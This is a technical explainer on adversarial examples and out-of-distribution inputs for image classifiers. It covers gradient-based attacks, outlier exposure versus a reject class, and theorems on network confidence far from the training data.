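# Adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs in the feature space and decision regions of ordinary and outlier-trained networks

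## Classifiers, feature spaces and inputs the network was not trained for

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label, such as "cat" or "truck", from a fixed list. Modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic. Training on many labelled pictures sets the constants in this arithmetic, which are called weights. Even classifiers that do very well on ordinary test pictures have trouble with two kinds of input. An *adversarial example* is a picture that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the network misclassifies it. An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input comes from a source other than the training classes, such as a photograph of a house number given to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

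A *vanilla network* (some papers write "naive") is trained only on labelled examples of its own classes. It assigns one of those classes to both adversarial and out-of-distribution inputs, often with high confidence. *Outlier training* adds images that belong to none of the classes and trains the network to reject them or to spread its confidence evenly over the classes. How well this works depends on where the inputs fall in the network's feature space and where the boundaries between its classes lie.

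Most experiments on the subject use a few small public datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. CIFAR-100 has photographs of the same size in a hundred other classes. SVHN contains house numbers from street photographs.

### From pixels to a label

To a network, an image is a list of numbers $x$, one for each colour value of each pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 of them, so it is a single point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, the *input space*. The layers of the network transform this list step by step into a shorter one, the feature vector $h$, and the space of all such vectors just before the output layer is the *feature space*. Abrahao (2026), in *GEODE*, for example, works mainly with ResNet-18, a common convolutional network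 (a design that slides small filters across the image), whose feature vector has 512 entries. The output layer does the rest:

$$h = g(x), \qquad z = Wh + b, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \hat{y} = \arg\max_k p_k .$$

Here $g$ stands for all the earlier layers together. The matrix $W$ has one row $w_k$ for each class, so the score (or *logit*) of class $k$ is $z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The softmax function, the third formula, turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one, and the predicted class $\hat{y}$ is the class with the largest number.

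For example, suppose a network has two features and three classes. The rows of $W$ are (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (−1, 1) for truck, and the constants are 0, 0 and 1. An image with features $h = (2, 1)$ then has scores of 2, 1 and 0, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the network classifies the image as a cat.

Training makes small adjustments to all the weights to lower a loss. The usual loss is *cross-entropy*, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. It is near zero when the true class has a probability near one, and it grows without limit as that probability goes to zero. If the toy image shows a cat, its loss is 0.41.

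### Decision boundaries and the missing "none of these"

The *decision boundary* between classes $i$ and $j$ is the set of inputs at which their scores tie for the highest. In feature space it is flat, since $z_i = z_j$ means

$$(w_i - w_j)\cdot h + (b_i - b_j) = 0 ,$$

which is the equation of a line in two dimensions and of a hyperplane in 512. In the toy network cat and dog tie where the two features are equal, dog and truck tie where the first feature is 1, and all three classes meet at the point (1, 1). In input space the same boundaries curve, because $g$ is not linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, describe the region of a class in a purely linear classifier as a polyhedron, a solid with flat faces, and approximate the curved region of a deep network by a fresh polyhedron around each point that they examine.

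A vanilla network assigns every possible input to one of its classes, because some class always has the largest score. There are about $10^{7398}$ possible 32×32-pixel colour images with 256 levels per value, and the network classifies all of them, although CIFAR-10 provides only 50,000 for training. Softmax does not fix this, because it depends only on the differences between scores. Very low scores of −10, −11 and −12 give exactly the same probabilities as the toy cat's scores. A high probability means that one class scores higher than the others, even if the image does not resemble that class.

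Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2018), in *Controlling Over-Generalization and Its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection*, call this behaviour over-generalization. They illustrate it with two crescents of points in a plane. A small vanilla network separates the crescents, but it also divides all the empty plane around them between the two classes. A network's *fooling regions* are the parts of input space that it assigns to a known class even though the inputs there do not belong to that class. Unrelated images easily fall into these regions. The paper's vanilla CIFAR-10 network labelled 95.56% of SVHN house numbers as an animal or a vehicle with a confidence above 50%.

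### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples lie in fooling regions too, but very close to images that the network gets right. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the shortest recipe for making one. Write $J(\theta, x, y)$ for the training loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on image $x$ with true label $y$. Training changes $\theta$ to lower $J$. The attack leaves $\theta$ alone and changes the image to raise $J$:

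$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, so each pixel value moves up or down by the same small amount $\epsilon$. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM, or FGS in some papers), and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) still uses the same formula.

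Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear score to explain why such a small change matters. If the score has $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, moving each input by $\epsilon$ in its worst direction shifts the score by $\epsilon m n$. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight of 0.1 and $\epsilon = 0.01$, each input contributes only about 0.001 on average, but the total shift is about 3, more than enough to change the classification of the cat in the toy example. On MNIST, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and $\epsilon = 0.25$, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%, although people can read the same digits without difficulty.

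The formula yields only a candidate, though. If the label does not change, the picture is a slightly noisy image and nothing more. Later attacks search harder:

- *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) repeats the gradient-sign step and pulls the image back whenever it strays beyond a fixed distance from the original, aiming for the most damaging change within that distance. Abbasi and colleagues call this iterated attack I-FGS. Abbasi (2020), in *Toward Robust Deep Neural Networks*, later keeps that name for a version whose steps are so short that they cannot overrun the limit.
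- *DeepFool* aims for the smallest change that carries the image over the nearest decision boundary.
- The *Carlini-Wagner* attack (C&W) aims for a small change that puts the image into a class of the attacker's choice, by a margin that the attacker can also set.

We can apply DeepFool's rule to the toy network by treating the two features as the input. The distance from a point to the boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is $|z_i - z_j| / \lVert w_i - w_j \rVert$. The cat at (2, 1) is 0.71 from the boundary with dog and 0.89 from the boundary with truck, so DeepFool moves it toward dog. In a real network the boundaries curve, so the algorithm computes flat approximations, moves the input to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then lengthen the total change by 2% to push the input across the boundary. Their changes were on average about five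 times smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method.

Whether a change to an input counts as small depends on how distance is measured. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) list three common measures: the number of altered pixels ($L_0$), the Euclidean length of the change ($L_2$), and the largest change to any single value ($L_\infty$). They acknowledge that none matches human perception perfectly. Their attack minimises the chosen distance plus a penalty that remains until the target class leads every other class by a margin $\kappa$. A larger $\kappa$ makes the network more confident in its mistake but requires more distortion.

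Because of these differences, a finding about where one attack's adversarial examples lie need not hold for another's. A DeepFool image lies just past a decision boundary, while a C&W image with a large $\kappa$ lies well inside the wrong class's region. The network whose gradients the attacker uses also matters. In a *white-box* attack, the attacker computes the change on the target network itself. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker computes it on another network and transfers the result, which often works because different networks make many of the same mistakes.

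### Out-of-distribution inputs, near and far

Researchers call OOD inputs *near-OOD* if they resemble the training data and *far-OOD* if they do not. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) point out in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* that CIFAR-10 has classes for automobiles and trucks but none for pickups, so the pickup trucks in CIFAR-100 are near-OOD for a network trained on CIFAR-10. House numbers and random noise are far-OOD for the same network. Whoever assembles the test sets the line between near and far by convention, and it always depends on the training set. Current researchers such as Abrahao report results for the two groups separately, because a detector that does well on one may do badly on the other.

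Unlike an OOD input, an adversarial example has a correct label among the network's classes. A cat image with altered pixels still shows a cat, and a perfect network would classify it as one. If the ten classes are all animals and vehicles, no label fits an image of a house number, so the best available response is to decline to classify it. An attacker computes an adversarial example against a particular network and keeps it close to a real image that resembles the training data. An OOD image exists independently of any network and can be at any distance from such images.

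Some datasets do not fit neatly into these categories. SVHN images come from a different source than MNIST images, but they also show digits, so a network trained on MNIST could in principle label them correctly. Abbasi does not count such shifted datasets as OOD. Researchers also disagree about how a network should handle adversarial examples. Some want it to classify them correctly. Others, including Abbasi, want it to detect and reject them, because they look like clean images to a person but differ from them statistically. Abbasi and colleagues also attribute adversarial and OOD errors to a common cause, over-generalization.

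### Two ways to train on outliers

The more direct form of outlier training gives the network somewhere to put unwanted inputs. The output layer gets one extra class, the *dustbin class*, and every training outlier carries its label. With $K$ ordinary classes, the loss is cross-entropy over $K+1$:

$$L_{\text{dustbin}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{in}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{out}}\left[-\log p_{K+1}(x')\right],$$

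where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over training images, "in" the labelled data and "out" the outliers. (In practice the programmer just appends the outliers to the training set, so their number sets the weight of the right-hand term.) Abbasi and colleagues call a convolutional network of this kind an *augmented CNN*. An input whose highest score is the dustbin's counts as rejected, and no threshold is needed. In feature space the dustbin is one more region with flat sides, and it takes over territory that the ordinary classes would otherwise hold.

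*Outlier exposure*, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, keeps the $K$ classes and changes the target on outliers to equal probabilities:

$$L_{\text{OE}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{in}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim \text{out}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x')\right].$$

The bracket on the right is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the network's output, and $\lambda$ is its weight; they used 0.5 for images. Abbasi instead uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of the gap between two distributions. This divergence differs from the bracket by the constant $\log K$, which does not affect training.

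Equal probabilities require equal scores, so outlier exposure pushes the features of outliers towards points where all the classes tie. In the toy network, that is the point (1, 1). A real feature space has many more such points, because ties between ten classes give nine equations in 512 unknowns, which in general leaves 503 dimensions free. The network still assigns every input to one of its $K$ classes. To reject outliers, the user sets a threshold and discards any input whose highest probability falls below it.

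It is unsettled whether a reject class or an equal-probability target works better. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried a reject class and found it less competitive than outlier exposure. Abbasi and colleagues report the opposite ranking. Their augmented CNN rejected 92.29% of SVHN images, against 25.32% for a network with the equal-probability target. But the augmented CNN was trained with real photographs as outliers, while the other network was trained with synthetic outliers made by a generator network, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the outliers.

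*Adversarial training* sounds similar and works differently. It shows the network altered images and keeps their true labels. Goodfellow and colleagues averaged the loss on each clean image with the loss on its fast-gradient-sign version, both with the label $y$. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) puts the method in its general form, as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

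$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{in}}\left[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Adversarial training searches, for each image, for the worst change $\delta$ within the limit, then trains the network on the changed image with its original label. In an experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, this cut the error on fast-gradient-sign images from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the remaining mistakes still had an average confidence of 81.4%. Outlier training differs in the label. Some researchers have put the same altered images into the dustbin class so that the network learns to reject them, which is outlier training with adversarial examples as the outliers.

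### One outlier under each loss

Suppose the toy network receives an image of a house number whose features are (2, 1), the same as the cat's. The scores are again 2, 1 and 0, so the network classifies the image as "cat" with a probability of 0.665. A vanilla loss has no term for this image, so training does not correct the answer.

Under outlier exposure, the image contributes a cross-entropy of 1.41 before weighting. The lowest possible value is $\log 3 = 1.10$, which the network reaches when it gives each class a probability of one third. The slope of this term with respect to each score is $p_k - 1/3$, which is +0.33 for cat, −0.09 for dog and −0.24 for truck. Training moves against the slope, so the cat score falls and the other two rise. The truck score rises even though the image shows a house number, because the target gives all three classes equal probability.

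The dustbin loss adds a fourth score, which starts at 0. The probabilities become 0.610, 0.225, 0.083 and 0.083, and the loss is $-\log 0.083 = 2.49$. The slopes are +0.61, +0.22, +0.08 and −0.92, so training lowers the scores of all three known classes and raises the dustbin score. Once the dustbin score passes 2, the network rejects the image, but the loss keeps falling as the score rises further. At a dustbin score of 5, with the others unchanged, the loss is 0.07.

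Adversarial training needs a true label, and a house number has none among the network's classes. If an attacker alters a picture of a truck until it has these same scores, its loss is $-\log 0.090 = 2.41$, and training pushes the probability of "truck" towards one.

| Training | Image | Target | Loss at the scores 2, 1, 0 | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | house number | none | no term | – |
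| Outlier exposure | house number | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 1.41 (times λ) | 1.10 (times λ) |
| Dustbin class | house number | all on the dustbin | 2.49 (dustbin score 0) | 0 |
| Adversarial training | altered truck | all on "truck" | 2.41 | 0 |

### How researchers score the results

A network with outlier exposure gives each input a score, such as its highest probability. The usual measure of how well this score separates known inputs from OOD ones is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen OOD input as more likely to be OOD than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Suppose three test images have highest probabilities of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60, and two outliers have 0.95 and 0.55. The outlier has the lower value in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 67%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

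On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues raised AUROC, averaged over many kinds of outlier, from 89.3% to 97.8% with outlier exposure. Abrahao later measured a rise from 88.03% to 94.14% with the same method on near-OOD images alone. But AUROC averages over all thresholds, and a user has to pick one, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms in use. In Hendrycks and colleagues' experiments, a threshold strict enough to catch 95% of outliers also raised false alarms on 34.9% of ordinary images before outlier exposure and on 9.5% after it.

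Abbasi and colleagues drop AUROC, since their augmented CNN has no threshold to vary. They count three outcomes instead. *Accuracy* is the share of inputs with the correct label, the *rejection rate* is the share that goes to the dustbin, and the *error rate* is the share that the network neither rejects nor classifies correctly. (One could still rank inputs by their dustbin probability and compute an AUROC from that, so the lack of a threshold is a choice about use more than a property of the network.)

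Their results on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images show why accuracy, rejection rate and error rate should be reported together. The vanilla network had an accuracy of 90.53% and an error rate of 9.47%. An augmented CNN, with CIFAR-100 images and blends of training images in its dustbin, had an accuracy of 86.65%, a rejection rate of 8.74% and an error rate of 4.61%. It made about half as many errors but also got fewer images right. Abbasi suggests weighing these results by giving a wrong answer a penalty of 1 and a rejection a smaller penalty $\delta$. The augmented network's total penalty per hundred images is then 4.61 + 8.74$\delta$, against 9.47 for the vanilla network, so it does better only if $\delta$ is less than about 0.56. A network that rejected everything would have an error rate of zero on any attack, so a low error rate on adversarial or OOD inputs means little without the accuracy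 on clean images.

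## What can be proved about confidence away from the training data

An ordinary network has to pick a class for every input, but in principle it could do so with low confidence where it has seen no data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a large family of networks, multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers makes the confidence in one of the classes approach 1.

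### Why confidence climbs along almost every ray

The proof starts from the ReLU function, $\max(0,t)$, which many networks apply to the output of every hidden unit. It keeps a positive number as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. Once we know which units sit at zero, the rest of the network is a chain of weighted sums, and such a chain collapses into a single weighted sum plus a constant (an *affine* function). Each unit has only two states, so there are finitely many patterns of zeros. Input space therefore splits into finitely many regions with flat sides, and on region $l$ the scores are

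$$f(x) = V^l x + a^l ,$$

with one row $v_k^l$ of the matrix $V^l$ for each class. Convolutions, residual connections, leaky ReLU and average or max pooling all preserve this structure. The attention layers of transformers do not, so the theorem does not cover them.

Now follow the ray $\alpha x$ outwards from the origin as $\alpha$ grows. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one never comes back to it, and after finitely many crossings it must enter a last region and stay there. From then on every score is a straight line in $\alpha$, with slope $v_k \cdot x$ for class $k$. If one class $k^*$ has the steepest slope, its probability is

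$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{k \neq k^*} e^{-\alpha (v_{k^*} - v_k)\cdot x \,+\, a_k - a_{k^*}}} ,$$

and every term in the sum shrinks to zero.

The smallest example has two classes, one input value $x$, and scores of $x$ and $-x$. For positive $x$, the gap between the scores is $2x$ and the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-2x})$, which is 0.88 at $x = 1$ and 0.99995 at $x = 5$. If all the training data lay between −1 and 1, this network would be more confident at 5 than on any training input.

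The theorem requires that no two classes have identical rows in $V^l$ in any region. Hein and colleagues call this condition very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it, though they do not prove that none does. Even with distinct rows, two classes can tie for the steepest slope in particular directions, which is why the theorem covers "almost any" input rather than every input. The toy network of cats, dogs and trucks has such a direction if we treat its two features as the input. Along (1, 1), the cat and dog scores both equal $\alpha$, while the truck score stays at $-\alpha + \alpha + 1 = 1$, so the probabilities of cat and dog each approach one half as $\alpha$ grows. Along (2, 1), the scores for cat, dog and truck are $2\alpha$, $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$. The cat score has the steepest slope, and the confidence in "cat" rises from 0.665 at $\alpha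 = 1$ to 0.993 at $\alpha = 5$.

Dividing all the scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only makes confidence rise more slowly as $a$ grows. With a divisor of 10, the two-class network reaches a confidence of 0.99995 at $a = 50$ instead of $a = 5$. Rejecting low-confidence inputs does not help either, because these inputs far from the training data have high confidence.

Not every classifier behaves like this. In a radial basis function network, an older design, the scores are sums of bumps centred on the training points $x_l$:

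$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_l \rVert^2} .$$

Far from all the training points, every bump fades toward zero, so the class scores become nearly equal. Hein and colleagues show that each class probability lies within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the squared distance to the nearest training point exceeds $\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{\alpha}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}$, where $\alpha$ now stands for the largest total difference between two classes' bump heights. With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 10$, every probability is between 0.09 and 0.11 beyond a distance of 2.16.

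Many newer networks replace ReLU with smooth functions, and the proof does not automatically apply to them. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a network that used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and found that it diverged on both sides of its data. A single GELU unit approaches a straight line on one side and zero on the other, which suggests that the network should diverge on only one side and flatten on the other. They warn against guessing a network's behavior from a single unit. They were studying how networks extrapolate, not the confidence of image classifiers.

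### Images have bounded pixels

Hein and colleagues concede that their theorem does not directly apply to images. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so every image lies in a box, and a ray leaves that box long before $\alpha$ gets large.

The researchers tested the construction by scaling up uniform random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. For ordinary networks, the median scaling factor was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10 and 28.1 on SVHN. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, so the researchers then set every value above 1 to exactly 1. The ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence to between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images, depending on the dataset. A factor of 8.1 raises every value above 0.12 to the maximum, so a typical CIFAR-10 input was a nearly white square with dark specks, which the network classified as an animal or a vehicle with more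 than 95% confidence.

Researchers have measured high confidence on images far from the training data, but no theorem makes it inevitable. Outlier training could therefore work within the range of valid pixel values, even when it must fail outside that range.

### What outliers can change in the outermost regions

Training on a finite set of outliers changes the weights, but the network is still a ReLU network, so the theorem still applies. To keep the confidence near $1/K$ along every ray, outlier exposure would have to make all $K$ slopes equal in every outermost region, a case the theorem's condition excludes. A network can represent such a tie, but an arbitrarily small change in the weights breaks it, and the confidence climbs again, perhaps very slowly. Hein and colleagues saw something like this when they trained networks to give equal probabilities on the most confidently classified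 inputs near noise images. The median scaling factor rose to about $3 \times 10^{15}$ on MNIST and to 45.3 on CIFAR-10, and stayed at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

With a dustbin class, the theorem covers $K+1$ scores. The confidence in some class must still approach 1 along almost every ray, but that class can be the dustbin. This happens if the dustbin score grows strictly faster along the ray than the other scores, which remains true after small enough changes to the weights. Suppose we give the two-class network a dustbin score of $2|x| - 3$, which two ReLU units can compute. The network then assigns inputs between −3 and 3 to the known classes and inputs outside that range to the dustbin. At $x = 10$ the scores are 10, −10 and 17, so the network rejects the input with a confidence of 0.999.

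The output layer alone cannot make the dustbin class surround the known classes. A straight-line dustbin score would need a slope above 1 to be the highest on the right and below −1 to be the highest on the left. In any feature space, the set of feature vectors for which one of several affine scores is the highest is convex, so it cannot surround anything outside it. If the dustbin encloses the known classes in input space, the earlier layers must have mapped far-away inputs from all directions into one convex part of feature space.

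### The dispute over outliers near the boundary

Whether training finds such an arrangement is disputed, and the answer depends on where the outliers lie. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) proposed training a generator network alongside the classifier to produce outliers close to the training data, and training the classifier to assign equal probabilities to all classes on them. The outliers were kept close because covering the whole space takes many more samples. The hope was that the effect of outliers at the edge of the data "might propagate to the entire out-of-distribution space".

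In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) argued from the ReLU theorem that training a network to give equal probabilities at the edge of the data would not keep its confidence low further out. Equal probabilities at the edge don't constrain the slopes of the class scores beyond it, and nothing in training makes those slopes equal. They recommended adding a dustbin class for outliers instead, since it only has to have the highest score in the outermost regions. To test this, they drew two classes of points in a plane from round Gaussian clouds centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), and counted everything more than three standard deviations from both centres as out-of-distribution. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 500 units, using outliers placed just around the clouds, and tested them on points from the square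 running from −50 to 50 on each axis. The equal-probability network was highly confident on many points far from both clouds, while the dustbin network rejected the outlying points.

When Vernekar and colleagues spread the training outliers over the whole square, both losses worked and neither had a clear advantage. The case for the dustbin is therefore empirical and limited to training outliers near the boundary. The researchers say they cannot guarantee that training will give the dustbin the highest score everywhere. Networks with sigmoid units, which level off instead of growing, had a milder form of the same problem.

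Outliers may not be able to cover the boundary at all. Even in the plane, the generator network of the 2017 proposal left parts of it uncovered after much tuning, and simple geometry suggests that the problem is much worse for images. Suppose outliers lie at distance $r$ from a training point, in both directions along every axis. In two dimensions that takes four outliers, and a point at distance $r$ in a diagonal direction is $0.77r$ from the nearest one, so it is closer to an outlier than to the training point. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image it takes 6,144 outliers, and a diagonal point is $1.40r$ from the nearest one, so it is closer to the training point. The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, which is a diagonal direction, and there are $2^{3072}$ such directions. This proves nothing about a trained network, because networks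 do not classify by nearest neighbour, but it does show how little of the space around a training point a realistic number of outliers can cover.

In a second paper, *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019), Vernekar and colleagues tried to make the covering more systematic. They assume that real images lie close to a curved surface of much lower dimension, the *data manifold*. Outliers must then cover two parts of the data's boundary, one just off the surface and the other on the surface but beyond the edge of the region that the data occupy. To make the first kind of outlier, they trained a generative model, found the directions along its surface at each training image, and moved the image in a random direction perpendicular to all of them. Their MNIST model has an 8-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional pixel space, which leaves 776 perpendicular directions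 around every digit. A dustbin network trained on both kinds of outlier did better than the equal-probability method in most of their tests, but good scores on datasets of letters and clothing do not prove that the dustbin encloses the digits.

### What ideal outlier training learns

Suppose that training had unlimited data, and a network flexible enough to give any output at any input. Let $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ be the densities of training images and training outliers around $x$, let $w$ be the weight of the outliers in the loss, and let $p(k|x)$ be the true probability of class $k$ for a training image at $x$. The loss is then a sum over inputs, and each input can have its best answer independently of the others. For a dustbin network with output $q$, the part of the loss at $x$ is

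$$-\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(k|x)\log q_k \;-\; w\,p_{\text{out}}(x)\log q_{K+1} .$$

An expression of the form $-\sum_j c_j \log q_j$, with the $q_j$ summing to one, is smallest when each $q_j$ is proportional to its $c_j$. The coefficients here add up to $p_{\text{in}} + w\,p_{\text{out}}$, so the ideal dustbin probability is

$$q_{K+1} = \frac{w\,p_{\text{out}}}{p_{\text{in}} + w\,p_{\text{out}}} .$$

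Outlier exposure splits the outliers' weight evenly over the $K$ classes, and the same rule gives

$$q_k = \frac{p(k|x)\,p_{\text{in}} + w\,p_{\text{out}}/K}{p_{\text{in}} + w\,p_{\text{out}}} .$$

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) proves the same two results. In its notation, $p(i|x)$ is the probability that $x$ comes from the training distribution, which equals $p_{\text{in}}/(p_{\text{in}} + w\,p_{\text{out}})$. The ideal outlier-exposure network outputs $p(i|x)\,p(k|x) + (1-p(i|x))/K$.

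Take ten classes, $w = 0.5$, and an image that would belong to one class with probability 0.9 if it were a training image:

| $p_{\text{out}}/p_{\text{in}}$ | Dustbin probability | Top known class in the dustbin network | Confidence under outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 1.8 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

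The dustbin becomes the most probable class where $w\,p_{\text{out}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{in}}$ times the largest $p(k|x)$, which happens here at a density ratio of 1.8. For an image halfway between two classes, with a largest class probability of 0.5, the ratio is 1. An ideal dustbin's region therefore extends further into the training data along the borders between known classes than in their interiors. The dustbin doesn't move these borders wherever training images have any density, because it scales all the known classes down by the same factor. Outlier exposure doesn't move them either, because it adds the same amount to each class.

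The ideal outputs under outlier exposure and for a dustbin network do not carry the same information. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that identifies the issuing country of a one-euro coin from a photograph of either side. One side differs by country and the other is common to all, so the right answer for the common side is equal probabilities. If the training outliers are poker chips, the ideal output under outlier exposure is equal probabilities for those too, so no confidence threshold can separate them from the common side of a coin. A dustbin network separates them easily because it has an extra class for outliers.

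Such cases seem to be rare in the standard tests. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained outlier-exposure and dustbin networks with the same architecture, schedule and outliers, and set each threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images. On average, outlier exposure accepted 19.5% of outliers and the dustbin probability accepted 19.3%, compared with 60.8% for vanilla networks. Hendrycks and colleagues and Abbasi and colleagues ranked the two methods in opposite orders, probably more because of differences in outliers and training than because of the choice of loss.

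The formula also suggests that outlier exposure may lower accuracy on unfamiliar images of known classes. If an input has $p_{\text{in}} = 0$ but $p_{\text{out}} > 0$, the ideal output gives every class the same probability, even when the input is a cat in an unfamiliar style. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one of them with outlier exposure, on images that showed the same classes under changed conditions. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10%. The paper attributes the drop to training the network to be uncertain over a large set of inputs. This explanation fits the formula, although a real network may lose accuracy for other reasons.

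*AOE* (2026) criticises the equal-probability target for a different reason. It proposes training the network on outliers with a softened copy of its own output as the target, computed by dividing the scores by a learned temperature $T$. For the toy scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 3 gives targets of 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23, and an infinite temperature gives outlier exposure's one third each. One of its theorems shows that, under certain conditions, the best finite temperature shrinks the margin between the confidence scores of ordinary images and those of outliers strictly less than equal targets do. The theorem does not bound the confidence of any particular network far from its data.

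### Where both densities vanish

Where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are both zero, the ideal probabilities become zero divided by zero. The network's output there doesn't affect the loss, so it depends on the architecture and the path that training took. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore advise choosing an outlier distribution that covers the whole image box. Uniform noise covers it, but training a network to tell photographs of ten classes from noise does little to make it reject photographs of an eleventh. Real photographs are much more informative as outliers, but they leave nearly all of the box uncovered.

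Adversarial examples may lie in this uncovered part. Hein and colleagues regard them as typically off the data manifold, and so out-of-distribution even though they are close to real images. On that view, $p_{\text{in}}$ is zero at an adversarial image of a cat. If the outliers are photographs of other things, $p_{\text{out}}$ is also zero there, and even perfect outlier training would not constrain the network's output at that image.

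But the answer depends on how much noise one counts as part of the data. Cameras add random noise to every picture, which thickens the manifold a little in all directions. If the noise is Gaussian and equally strong in every direction, its density depends only on the length of the change. An adversarial change then has the same density as a harmless random change of equal length, $p_{\text{in}}$ is positive, and the ideal network labels the picture correctly. A trained network's error would then come from its finite training set, which contains no example of the adversarial change because random noise almost never points in that direction.

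Finite samples matter just as much when the outliers cover the box. If the outliers are uniform noise and images lie on a thin manifold, the ideal dustbin network would reject every adversarial example that leaves the manifold. In a similar case, Hein and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks to assign equal probabilities to all classes on smoothed noise. This lowered average confidence on new noise from 0.825 to 0.100, the minimum for ten classes, but left it at 1.000 on adversarial examples made from test images. Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that their results describe a limit, which a real network can approach arbitrarily slowly.

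### A guarantee built from densities

If the trouble is that a trained network has no fixed behaviour where it has no data, one remedy is to put the two densities into the model explicitly. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, take an ordinary ReLU classifier with outputs $\hat p(k|x,i)$ and fit two further functions, $\hat p_{\text{in}}$ and $\hat p_{\text{out}}$, each a sum of Gaussian bumps. The final output is the ideal outlier-exposure formula with these estimates in it:

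$$\hat p(k|x) = \frac{\hat p(k|x,i)\,\hat p_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\,\hat p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\hat p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\,\hat p_{\text{out}}(x)} .$$

A Gaussian never reaches zero, so the formula is defined everywhere. The guarantee also requires every Gaussian in $\hat p_{\text{out}}$ to be wider than every Gaussian in $\hat p_{\text{in}}$. The narrower Gaussians decay faster, so the outlier density dominates far from the data and every class probability tends to $1/K$. The theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which no class probability exceeds $(1+\epsilon)/K$.

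For example, in one dimension, let $\hat p_{\text{in}}$ and $\hat p_{\text{out}}$ be Gaussians with the same centre and standard deviations 1 and 2. Take $\lambda = 1$ and ten classes, and suppose the ReLU part has confidence 1 everywhere. The combined confidence is then 0.70 at the centre, 0.38 at distance 2 and 0.104 at distance 4.

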